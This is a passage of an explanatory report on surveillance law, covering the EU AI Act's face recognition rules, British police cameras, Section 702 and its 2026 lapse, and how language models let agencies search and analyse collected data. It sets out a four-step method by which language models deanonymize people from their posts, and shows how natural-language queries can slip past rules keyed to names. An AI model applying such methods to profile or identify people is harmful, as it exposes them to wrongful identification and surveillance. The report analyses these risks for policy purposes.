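| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postpones other duties |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for high-risk biometric systems apply |

Enactment took three years and two months from the proposal, and the prohibitions began to bind almost eight months after that.

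The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists the two bans most relevant to face recognition. One covers "real-time remote biometric identification", identifying people at a distance as they pass, by law enforcement in public spaces. The other covers building a face database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview had done.

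Police may still use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass its own law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours.

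In a country with such a law, for example, police could get permission to look for the face of a child missing from a railway station on live cameras in a defined area. They could not do the same for a bicycle thief, but they might search the previous day's recordings for the thief's face. The act does not ban face searches of stored footage, but it treats them as high-risk and requires a link to a particular crime and, in most cases, approval within 48 hours.

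The EU has postponed those rules for stored footage. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that under the 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, duties for high-risk systems such as biometric ones start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high risk systems including biometrics* confirms that law enforcement is among the fields affected. The ban on live identification stayed in place, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. European data protection law also continues to limit police searches, but for now the act itself is stricter about live identification than about police searches of stored images.

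The delay was partly due to late technical standards, which companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The postponement took effect six days before the original deadline.

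In March 2025, weeks after the AI Act's prohibition took effect, the Hungarian parliament extended police face recognition to minor offences and to banned events such as Budapest Pride. Critics argued that this broke the act. That depends partly on whether checking a still image soon after a camera records it counts as "real-time", because the act's strictest rule applies only to real-time use.

### *Bridges* and Britain's promised law

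Newham, in east London, connected face recognition software to street cameras in 1998. South Wales Police began a larger trial of live face recognition in 2017. Its cameras were operating near Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, when he went Christmas shopping that year and when he attended a protest in 2018. Bridges sued, and the Court of Appeal ruled for him in August 2020.

The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The interference with Bridges's private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", the test Britain had failed in *Malone*. The force had also prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. But the judges considered the intrusion on Bridges proportionate. They did not require an act of Parliament, so police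 could correct the excessive discretion by writing better policies.

Parliament legislated less than a year after *Malone*, but more than six years after *Bridges* it has not passed a law on face recognition. This seems to be because the two courts differed in what they would accept as a remedy. After 2020, British police could keep using the cameras without waiting for a statute.

In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition, brought by Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and the campaigner Silkie Carlo. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* describes how a system mistook Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Local Government Lawyer reports that the court rejected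 the claimants' argument that the policy allowed excessive discretion.

The government decided to legislate anyway. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the current rules a "vast patchwork". The proposed law would require police to have intelligence that wanted people might be in an area before scanning faces there, and to use software that independent testers had checked for bias. A watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules.

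Police are expanding their use of live face recognition in the meantime. The government has paid to triple the number of vans with live cameras, and the Metropolitan Police planned fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Police also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the previous year, but that comparison alone can't show how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

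The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November, when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, published his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plans but asked which safeguards would be in the act and which in a code of practice, which is easier to update for new technology but also easier to weaken.

### Do smaller legislatures act sooner?

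Counting from the Georgetown study of October 2016, the American record appears to show that they do:

| Legislature | Law | Trigger lag |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | 2 years 7 months |
| Washington State | March 2020 | 3 years 5 months |
| Maine | Mid-2021 | About 4 years 8 months |
| Maryland | May 2024 | 7 years 7 months |
| US Congress | None | More than 10 years |

But San Francisco is in the table because it was first, and there are thousands of cities. Suppose each of 1,000 councils had a 0.2 percent chance of passing a ban in a given year. The chance that at least one would pass a ban that year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. A national legislature with a 10 percent chance would usually act later than the fastest city, although it would be 50 times as likely to act in a given year as any particular city.

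Most American cities have not legislated on face recognition. Roughly two dozen cities and counties have passed bans, in a country with about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, whereas 15 of the 50 states had some limits by the end of 2024. Some councils had no reason to act because their police lacked the technology or a state law already applied. Even so, the figures don't support a general rule that smaller legislatures act faster. The European Union, with about 450 million people, enacted its rules before most American states had any.

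Small legislatures have fewer members to persuade and can pass a simple ban in months. They can also undo it quickly, as New Orleans did in 19 months. Their laws apply to the fewest agencies, so a San Francisco detective could evade the city's ban by asking a colleague outside the city to run the search.

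## Language models applied to collected data, 2023 to 2026

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make text easier to search, much as face recognition made old photographs searchable. An agency that holds millions of e-mails can use a model to find messages on a subject, whatever their wording. It can also use the model to assess whether two accounts belong to the same person, or to summarize someone's friendships and opinions. Such AI-enabled analysis draws new information from records the state already has or can buy.

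Most surveillance law regulates how the state obtains information, and far fewer rules govern what officers do with it afterwards. This was tolerable partly because reading is slow. An analyst who read 200 messages a day, 250 days a year, would read 50,000 in a year. At that rate, it would have taken 5,000 analysts a year to read the 250 million communications collected under Section 702 in 2011. The shortage of analysts protected people, although no statute mentioned it. Language models remove much of that protection because they can read what the state has already collected, which doesn't require returning to a judge.

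### Searching by word and by meaning

An ordinary search engine keeps a list of the documents that contain each word, so an analyst who types an e-mail address gets the messages in which it appears. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the Texas Law Review article on Section 702, contrasts this with a semantic index, in which a language model converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model converts the analyst's question the same way, and the software returns the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's.

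A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

With only two numbers in each list, a question at (3, 4) and a message at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A message at (4, −3) scores 0 against the same question. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per list. A message that reads "bring everyone to the square at six" could score highly against a question about a protest, even though it doesn't contain the word "protest".

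A language model can then read the best results, connect them and write an answer. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* uses the example of an analyst who asks who is organising a protest:

| | Search for a person | Question to a model |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst enters | An American's e-mail address | "Who is organising the protest?" |
| The software returns | Messages containing the address | Messages about organising it, and the likely organisers |
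| The log records | The address | The question, without any American's name |

The special rules for Americans depend on what the analyst types. A US-person query is a search of Section 702 data using a term associated with an American, such as a name or telephone number. An NSA analyst needs approval from the agency's lawyers before using such a term. The question about the protest doesn't contain one, so an analyst might find the same American without that approval.

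### Tools the intelligence court approved

Two redacted opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court are the best public evidence of what the agencies do. In 2023 the NSA rewrote its Section 702 procedures to separate "querying" from "processing". Before querying the data, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose and record a justification based on facts. Processing includes any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the data, as long as the software does not show the results to a person or act on them. The NSA exempted processing from the rules on queries, although the statute contains no such exemption.

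The court approved the change, reasoning that sorting messages does not intrude on anyone's privacy until somebody retrieves or uses them. It also approved a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from the main collection, because analysts still had to submit a query to see their contents and the smaller sets were less likely to contain Americans' information. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as they arrive. Analysts can choose to use the tool when running a search, and it returns only information related to the search terms.

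*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that these tools probably resemble a search engine with a language model attached. This is an educated guess based on the unredacted passages of the opinions, leaked documents about older NSA systems and press reports that the agencies are investing in language models. Just Security notes that any analysis the court has made of AI in the programme remains classified.

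The court worried, however, that software might put an American on a no-fly list without any official reading her messages, and it treated automated actions of this kind as queries. A query must have a justification in advance, and current AI would struggle to provide one without first looking at the protected data. The article therefore concludes that a human analyst must start every search.

Its broader argument is that information inside a closed computer system is harmless until a person sees it or the system acts on it. This explains the no-fly example well but gives too little weight to how processing makes later queries more revealing. If software has already grouped every message by subject and likely author, one permitted question may reveal what once took hundreds of searches to find. The court treated the processing as a minor intrusion and the question as an ordinary query, so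 its analysis didn't fully account for how much more the analyst learns.

### Deletion dates and masked names

The rules for stored data also depend on how much people can read. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it meets a foreign intelligence need. Just Security argues that a model could draft these justifications faster than any official could properly check them. Analysts may also keep more material in case a model later finds a connection in it. The five-year limit would still exist but cover much less data.

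Intelligence agencies usually replace an American's name in their reports with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, and that agency records the request and its decision. A language model given several reports might infer the name from the person's job, travel and contacts. The reader would then have no reason to ask, and there might be no record that anyone had identified the person.

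Both problems are worse for information collected under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that governs most intelligence collection abroad. The order permits bulk collection without a specific target, and no court supervises it. Under one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The executive branch writes the rules for searching this data for information about Americans. These rules are looser than Section 702's, and reforming Section 702 alone would not change them.

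### Naming people from what they write

Methods for linking records to a person predate language models. Researchers had shown years earlier that four points of time and place are enough to single out 95 percent of people in a set of mobile phone records. These methods needed structured data, such as coordinates or film ratings, and identifying someone from ordinary writing usually took a patient investigator.

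Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could identify people from their online posts, as an investigator would. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal web addresses. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it who the person was.

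The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, it identified 25 to 52 percent of them, and 72 to 90 percent of its answers were right.

A harder test used interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and then published. The agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, misidentified two and declined to name the rest. Those figures are less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

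Lermen and colleagues also built a system for searching large sets of profiles, to see which step did the work:

1. A model extracts clues from each person's posts, such as interests, work history and writing style.
2. The system compares the clues by meaning and picks the most similar candidates.
3. A model reasons about which candidate, if any, is the same person.
4. The system scores its confidence and gives no answer when the score is too low.

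When set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system matched 45.1 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. An older statistical method matched 0.1 percent. Without the reasoning step, in which a model assesses the evidence, the new system matched only 4.4 percent, so most of the gain came from that step rather than from the search by meaning. At the same accuracy, the system matched 2.8 percent of Reddit users across different film communities.

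The Hacker News result probably overstates the danger to people who are trying to hide, because the users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers acknowledge that such people are easier to identify than most. Nearly all the large tests also assumed that the right person was among the candidates. In actual investigations the right person is often missing, which would raise the share of wrong answers.

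The cost of trying to identify an account's owner is low enough to change who gets investigated. At $1 to $4 per account, an agency could try to identify the owners of 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000. If it got 10,000 names and 90 percent were right, 1,000 people would be wrongly linked to something a stranger wrote. Besides public posts, an agency may hold private messages and can buy location records.

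Models can also profile people without naming them. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess facts such as their age, income and home town. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. A careful human reader could have made many of the same guesses, but could not have done so for millions of people.

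Predictions about future conduct are harder to check than names. If a model flags a man as a threat and he never attacks anyone, the agency cannot tell whether the model was wrong or something changed his mind. Just Security adds that analysts must be able to trace each claim in a finished intelligence report to its source, which is difficult when a model produced the claim. A system that cites the messages it used would help, but the government has not disclosed whether its tools cite their sources.

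### Germany's ruling on data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already treated analysis as an intrusion in its own right. In 2017, police in the state of Hesse began using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It connects police databases that officers previously had to search one at a time. Hesse passed a law authorising such analysis in 2018, and Hamburg later passed a similar one.

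On 16 February 2023 the court ruled that the main crime-prevention provisions in both laws were unconstitutional. The police had already collected the data, and the states argued that the software only made existing work more efficient. The judges answered that combining the data could produce new knowledge about a person, in some cases close to a full profile. The police therefore needed a separate justification to analyse data they had been allowed to collect.

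Police files also include people who are not suspects, such as a woman who once reported a burglary or the neighbour who witnessed it. On a linked platform, officers could connect either of them to a suspect through a shared address or telephone number. The software might then suggest a relationship that no officer had reason to look for.

The court left legislators two ways to write a valid law. The law could permit far-reaching analysis if it required police to have specific facts pointing to a danger to something as important as a person's life or freedom. Or it could let police use the software on weaker grounds if it sharply limited the data and the methods. The judges added that self-learning systems could make the intrusion more serious, because they may develop their own patterns instead of applying ones that officers understand.

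Hamburg's provision became void immediately, though its police had not been using it. The court let Hesse keep its provision in a restricted form until 30 September 2023, and the state parliament passed a replacement that summer, less than six months after the ruling. Other states used the ruling as a guide to authorising the software. Bavaria passed its law in July 2024. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025, before they had legal authority to use the product, and the state parliament granted that authority in November.

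The German court's rule fits language models better than most American law does, because it depends on what the police can learn rather than how they got the data. The rule has not made police data analysis rare, and the Society for Civil Rights, a German group that supported the 2023 case, returned to the court in 2025 to challenge Bavaria's law. The group argues that the law still exposes too many people the police do not suspect of anything.

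### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A defense contract made the limits on AI analysis a public issue in the United States. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was soon handling classified information, and US forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, according to press reports cited in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*.

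The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and that this was legal only because the law had not caught up. Anthropic continued to support the use of its models for foreign intelligence.

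The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal. It also said that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

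The two sides could both reject "mass domestic surveillance" and still disagree, because they defined it differently. According to Just Security, the government does not apply the term to data it buys from brokers, or to Americans' messages that it collects while targeting foreigners. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have stopped the government from using a model to analyse both.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that the law should set the rules rather than companies, but that argument is weaker when the law has no rule on the subject. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a contract binds only one supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within a day of the order against Anthropic. After public criticism, OpenAI amended its agreement to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Because of the word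 "intentional", the ban may not cover messages that agencies collect incidentally, and the parties can change the contract without telling the public.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would put limits like Anthropic's into law. It would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and restrict autonomous weapons. Congress has not passed it. Wyden's Government Surveillance Reform Act, introduced the same month, would restrict data purchases and searches for Americans' information. Just Security supports that bill's aims but argues that Congress must also deal with language models directly. At a minimum, it wants agencies to disclose how their models perform and affect Americans, and to show that the rules on deletion, masking and searches still work when analysts use the models. Executive branch policies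 are a poor substitute for legislation because a new administration can rescind them, as President Biden's successor did with his framework for AI in national security.

### From renewal to lapse

Section 702 was the obvious place for Congress to add rules on AI because it had an expiry date. Congress last renewed it in April 2024, for two years. The renewal act wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for US-person queries into law and barred most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. It also prohibited the collection of messages that merely mention a target.

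House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the act and point out that 147 members of their party voted for it. A proposal to require a warrant for most US-person queries failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. Goitein (2026), director of the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that the act also allowed the government to demand help from "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. None of the act's provisions dealt with AI, although the court had approved the NSA's new processing rules the year before.

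The next renewal took longer than Congress had allowed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The intelligence court approves another year of collection |
| April | Congress extends the law from 20 to 30 April |
| 30 April | Congress extends it again, to 12 June, after the Senate rejects a three-year renewal |
| Early June | President Trump chooses Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence |
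| 12 June | The law lapses |

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* went to print between the last extension and the lapse. It called a lapse unlikely because Congress had never allowed one, which was a fair reading of the record. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that members of Congress had been moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement.

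The choice of Pulte disrupted those talks. He ran the federal housing finance regulator and was known for using the post to attack people Trump regarded as enemies. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the power while Pulte was Trump's choice to oversee them. Trump named a different permanent director on 11 June but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". Both chambers tried and failed to pass an extension that week, then left Washington.

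Legislators had extended the law only for short periods because of the dispute over a warrant, but distrust of one official seems to have caused it to lapse. Both issues were unrelated to how agencies use AI.

### Why collection may continue until March 2027

The intelligence court's March 2026 approval survived the lapse because the law that created Section 702 keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The order is classified, but the Brennan Center calculates that it expires on 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

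A company that refused to supply data would risk a fine of $250,000 a day, and the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge. The government also has a precedent from the same court, which ruled when the temporary Protect America Act expired in 2008 that a company still had to obey a directive issued under it.

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, and Goitein both thought the lapse posed a limited risk, smaller than the politics suggested. Gerstell told McDaniel that it was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could avoid.

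After the order expires, the government would generally have to return to the 1978 rules and get an individual court order for each target. It had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. Many would not qualify for such an order, because Section 702 never required targets to be agents of a foreign power. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

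### The defence bill

Congress had not restored the power by early December 2026, through the annual defence bill or otherwise. On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include it.

Congress nearly always passes a defence bill, but the 2026 one was in more doubt than usual. It passed the House in July by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version because they objected to the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

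Baratta reports that Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected "a very different 702" if renewal waited for the new Congress in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes Himes and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia as pushing for a vote before January. In June, Warner was among the Democrats who denounced the choice of Pulte.

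Opponents wanted to wait for the same reason. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. They wanted a separate debate in which members could vote on a warrant requirement and on purchased data.

### Would a warrant rule cover a language model?

Goitein argues that US-person queries defeat the purpose of Section 702. The government may collect the messages without a warrant because it is targeting a foreigner, but an FBI agent who then searches them for an American is investigating someone whose messages the agent would ordinarily need a warrant to read. The FBI has misused these queries, including to search for people arrested during protests and for political donors.

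One court has agreed that such searches need a warrant. Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, was arrested in 2011 and pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He learned only after his sentencing that some of the evidence had come from Section 702. In 2019 an appeals court held that searching the stored messages was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, even though the government had collected them lawfully. It compared the search to opening a lawfully seized phone, as in *Riley*.

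In February 2025, a trial judge ruled that the searches for Hasbajrami should have had warrants. The searches took place over many months, and the government could not explain how seeking a warrant would have hindered it. The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed approved procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) notes that the decision was under appeal and that it conflicts with the intelligence court, which does not require a warrant for such searches.

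Adam Klein, a former chairman of the federal privacy oversight board, argues that a warrant requirement would deprive agencies of valuable intelligence and do little to protect privacy. Agencies often search collected data for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not yet have probable cause. If a foreign hacker's messages mention an engineer at an American power company, for example, officials may want to know whether she is a victim, a target for recruitment or an accomplice. If she is a victim, they have no grounds for a warrant against her.

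Supporters of the existing rules also dispute the legal argument. *Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares a query to the FBI's use of a suspect's tax returns, which the government already holds. The comparison is weak, because a taxpayer knowingly sends the form to the government, while the engineer did not send it her e-mail. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* makes a better case for the intelligence court's position, arguing that a phone may contain a person's whole life, while Section 702 data include only an American's contacts with foreign targets.

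The FBI reported 119,383 US-person queries in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. With only about 20 queries a day, a warrant requirement looks more practical than it once did, but it would also protect fewer people. Goitein cautions that the FBI has not tracked all its queries, so the true number may be much higher.

Neither argument, as usually put, deals with AI. A rule triggered by a search for an American's name would not cover a question such as "which Americans have helped this charity move money abroad?" The answer could identify dozens of people the analyst never named. Existing procedures have the same weakness, because officials check the recorded search terms and a count of US-person queries would not include the question. If agents learned to ask questions instead of typing names, the published count could fall while they read more Americans' messages.

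A rule could instead apply whenever an official reads an American's messages or a summary of them, however the software found them. The Congressional Research Service describes the current warrant bills as covering the government's "access" to Americans' information, so they might apply to some AI searches if the final wording is broad enough. Such a rule would be harder to follow, because software would have to recognise which messages belong to Americans before showing an answer, and an e-mail address often doesn't reveal its owner's nationality.

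## The delays compared, and what triggered each law

Twelve surveillance laws, ten American and two British, have exact dates for both their trigger and their enactment. The table lists them by trigger lag, the time between those two dates, from shortest to longest. A law counts as an extension if it gave the state a new power or preserved or restored an old one. A dash means the date of first use is unknown or the law was not a response to one particular new method.

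| Trigger | Type of trigger | Statute | Trigger lag in months | Total lag | Effect on surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 11 September 2001 | Attack | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 1.5 | – | Extended |
| EU data retention ruling, 8 April 2014 | Ruling against the state | British emergency act, 17 July 2014 | 3.3 | – | Extended |
| *Katz*, 18 December 1967 | Ruling against the state | Title III, 19 June 1968 | 6.0 | About 73 years | Both |
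| *Malone*, 2 August 1984 | Ruling against the state | Interception of Communications Act, 25 July 1985 | 11.7 | At least 48 years | Both |
| Bork's video list, 25 September 1987 | Disclosure | Video Privacy Protection Act, 5 November 1988 | 13.4 | – | Restricted |
| Microsoft's appeal, 14 July 2016 | Ruling against the state | CLOUD Act, 23 March 2018 | 20.3 | – | Extended |
| Snowden's first leak, 5 June 2013 | Disclosure | USA FREEDOM Act, 2 June 2015 | 23.9 | 13 years 8 months | Restricted |
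| *Zurcher*, 31 May 1978 | Ruling for the state | Privacy Protection Act, 13 October 1980 | 28.4 | – | Restricted |
| *Miller*, 21 April 1976 | Ruling for the state | Right to Financial Privacy Act, 10 November 1978 | 30.7 | – | Restricted |
| Warrantless programme revealed, 16 December 2005 | Disclosure | FISA Amendments Act, 10 July 2008 | 30.8 | 6 years 9 months | Extended |
| CIA spying revealed, 22 December 1974 | Disclosure | FISA, 25 October 1978 | 46.1 | 33 years | Restricted |
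| *Smith*, 20 June 1979 | Ruling for the state | Electronic Communications Privacy Act, 21 October 1986 | 88.0 | At least 17 years | Restricted |

Legislatures may have sped up much less than the total lags suggest. The lags fall from 73 years for the telephone tap to less than seven for the warrantless programme, but a capability that the state first used in 2001 cannot have a completed lag of more than 25 years, so the longest delays of this century are not in the column yet. Face recognition and cell-site simulators, for example, still have no federal statute.

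### A median of 22 months, or 28

The median trigger lag across the twelve cases is 672 days, or about 22 months. This is the midpoint between the sixth-shortest lag, 617 days for the CLOUD Act, and the seventh, 727 days for the USA FREEDOM Act.

This figure leaves out triggers that Congress has passed no law in response to, including three rulings that belong in the comparison. By 5 December 2026, almost 16 years had passed since *Warshak* on stored e-mail, almost 15 years since *Jones* on GPS trackers and about eight and a half years since *Carpenter* on cell-tower records. All three delays are already longer than the delay for the slowest law in the table.

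The survival estimate tracks the share of the fifteen cases still without a law. After the USA FREEDOM Act, at 23.9 months, eight cases remained, or 53 percent. After the Privacy Protection Act, at 28.4 months, seven remained, or 47 percent. The median delay is about 28 months because that is when the share first fell below half.

Including *Chatrie*, which is only five months old and drops out after the two fastest laws, leaves the median at 28 months.

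Germany's 2021 foreign intelligence law came 11 months after the constitutional court's ruling. Adding it to the twelve enacted laws lowers their median delay from 22 months to 20. Including the three unanswered rulings as well brings the total to sixteen cases, and exactly half of these are still without a new law at any point between 23.9 and 28.4 months. Any figure in that range could be the median, and the usual choice is the midpoint, about 26 months.

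The choice of statute matters about as much. Congress answered the 2005 disclosure twice, first with the temporary Protect America Act and then with the FISA Amendments Act. Measuring to the temporary act reduces that lag from 31 months to 20. The median for the twelve laws then falls from 22 months to 20, and the median that includes the unanswered rulings falls from 28 to 24.

Twelve cases would give only a rough estimate of the median delay even if they were a random sample of all surveillance laws. With a random sample, the confidence interval for the median, at about 96 percent, would run from the third-shortest delay to the tenth, or from 6 to 31 months. Including the three unanswered rulings changes the range to between about one year and more than seven years.

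The sample is also not random. These laws all have well-known triggers that historians can date, and a law that emerged from years of quiet committee work would be hard to include because it has no such trigger. Ten of the twelve come from one legislature, and some, such as FISA and the Right to Financial Privacy Act, share a cause. The median is therefore a poor forecast of the delay for the next law, though it describes these twelve reasonably well.

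### Which triggers led to fast laws

Among groups with more than one case, the four rulings against the state have the shortest median lag, about nine months. The median is 27 months for the four disclosures and 31 months for the three rulings that let surveillance continue.

But the government also lost *Warshak*, *Jones* and *Carpenter*, and Congress has not passed a law in response to any of them. Legislatures seem to have acted when only a statute could give the government what it wanted. After *Carpenter*, police could still ask a judge for an ordinary warrant to get a week of tower records. The Microsoft and EU rulings, however, threatened to leave evidence beyond the reach of any American or British warrant. After *Katz*, the 1934 Communications Act still kept wiretap evidence out of federal trials even if a judge had approved the tap.

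*Malone* fits the pattern less well, because British police could physically have kept tapping phones. But Britain would have remained in breach of a treaty until Parliament gave the practice a legal basis.

Cases outside the table mostly fit this explanation. Germany's 2008 ruling left police with no lawful way to search computers secretly, and a law followed within a year. *Halford* and *Bridges* hardly hindered the British police, and Parliament took three years to respond to the first and has not responded to the second. But the explanation was formed after the outcomes were known, which makes it weaker than a prediction. With so few cases, it is usually possible to find some feature that separates the fast from the slow.

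The median lag of 31 months for rulings that permitted surveillance is probably too short, because it leaves out rulings that Congress never responded to with a law. *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*, by the law professor Daniel Solove (2005), describes rulings that still had no such response when he wrote. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car on public roads with a tracking device. In 1986 it allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air with a camera far more powerful than the human eye. Adding these two rulings to *Zurcher*, *Miller* and *Smith* raises the median to 88 months.

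The table also omits the disclosures about cell-site simulators, police face recognition databases and purchased phone locations, which have led to no federal statute. Adding them to the four disclosures in the table raises the median delay from 27 months to 46. It is therefore unusual for a scandal to produce a law within two years, and people remember the scandals that do partly because a law followed.

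The direction of a law also appears to matter. The four extensions have a median lag of 12 months, and the six restrictions have one of 30 months. This comparison excludes the two laws that did both. There are 210 ways to pick four laws from the remaining ten, and 18 of them produce a group that ranks at least as fast overall as the extensions. If direction had nothing to do with speed, a pattern this strong would therefore appear about 9 percent of the time. That is suggestive, but most researchers would want stronger evidence.

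### Laws with more than one trigger

Several of the laws had more than one trigger, and the lag depends on which one it is measured from. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* attributes Title III to police arguments about organised crime as well as to *Berger* and *Katz*. Counting from Robert Kennedy's death on 6 June 1968 would cut the lag to 13 days, though Congress had nearly finished the bill by then.

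Counting the USA FREEDOM Act from the appeals court's ruling would cut its lag from two years to 26 days. Researchers can at least avoid choosing the date that best suits their argument by applying a consistent rule, such as always counting from the first event that put the specific practice on the agenda.

Attacks trigger new laws less reliably than the Patriot Act suggests, since the law that followed the Oklahoma City bombing took a year. In 2001 the Justice Department already had a list of proposals, which probably sped up the law more than the shock of the attacks did. Expiry dates are not fully reliable triggers either, since Section 702 lapsed despite having one.

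### Regan on why privacy bills stall

In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), the political scientist Priscilla Regan studied how Congress dealt with computer databases, wiretapping and lie detectors. She lists thirteen privacy laws passed from 1968 to 1991, but notes that many more bills failed, including ones on medical records and the sale of personal information. The table above omits most of these failed bills.

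Regan's explanation starts from Americans' general view of privacy as an individual's right to control access to himself and information about him. Under that definition, privacy means different things to different people, and legislators weigh it against goals that sound more definite, such as catching criminals or detecting fraud. The organisations that want to use a new technology know exactly what they would lose under a restriction, while most other people assume they have enough privacy until something happens to them.

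The National Research Council's *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007) quotes her finding that major privacy bills had been on the agenda "for years, if not decades" before they passed. Members of Congress had little to gain at elections from championing them. The council also uses the political scientist James Q. Wilson's classification of policies by who bears the burden and who benefits. A ban on buying phone locations would burden a few agencies and data brokers, which have strong reason to resist. It would benefit everyone who carries a phone, but too slightly for most people to notice. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", and such a bill usually needs a determined politician to push it through.

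Privacy law has had some champions in Congress. Senator Sam Ervin pursued limits on government databases until Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974, and Robert Kastenmeier led the House's work on the 1986 communications act. But a champion cannot easily overcome what the council calls popular ambivalence. It cites the writer David Brin, who observed that people want privacy for themselves and accountability for everybody else. For example, a voter may object to police buying her location history but want them to buy that of a violent neighbour.

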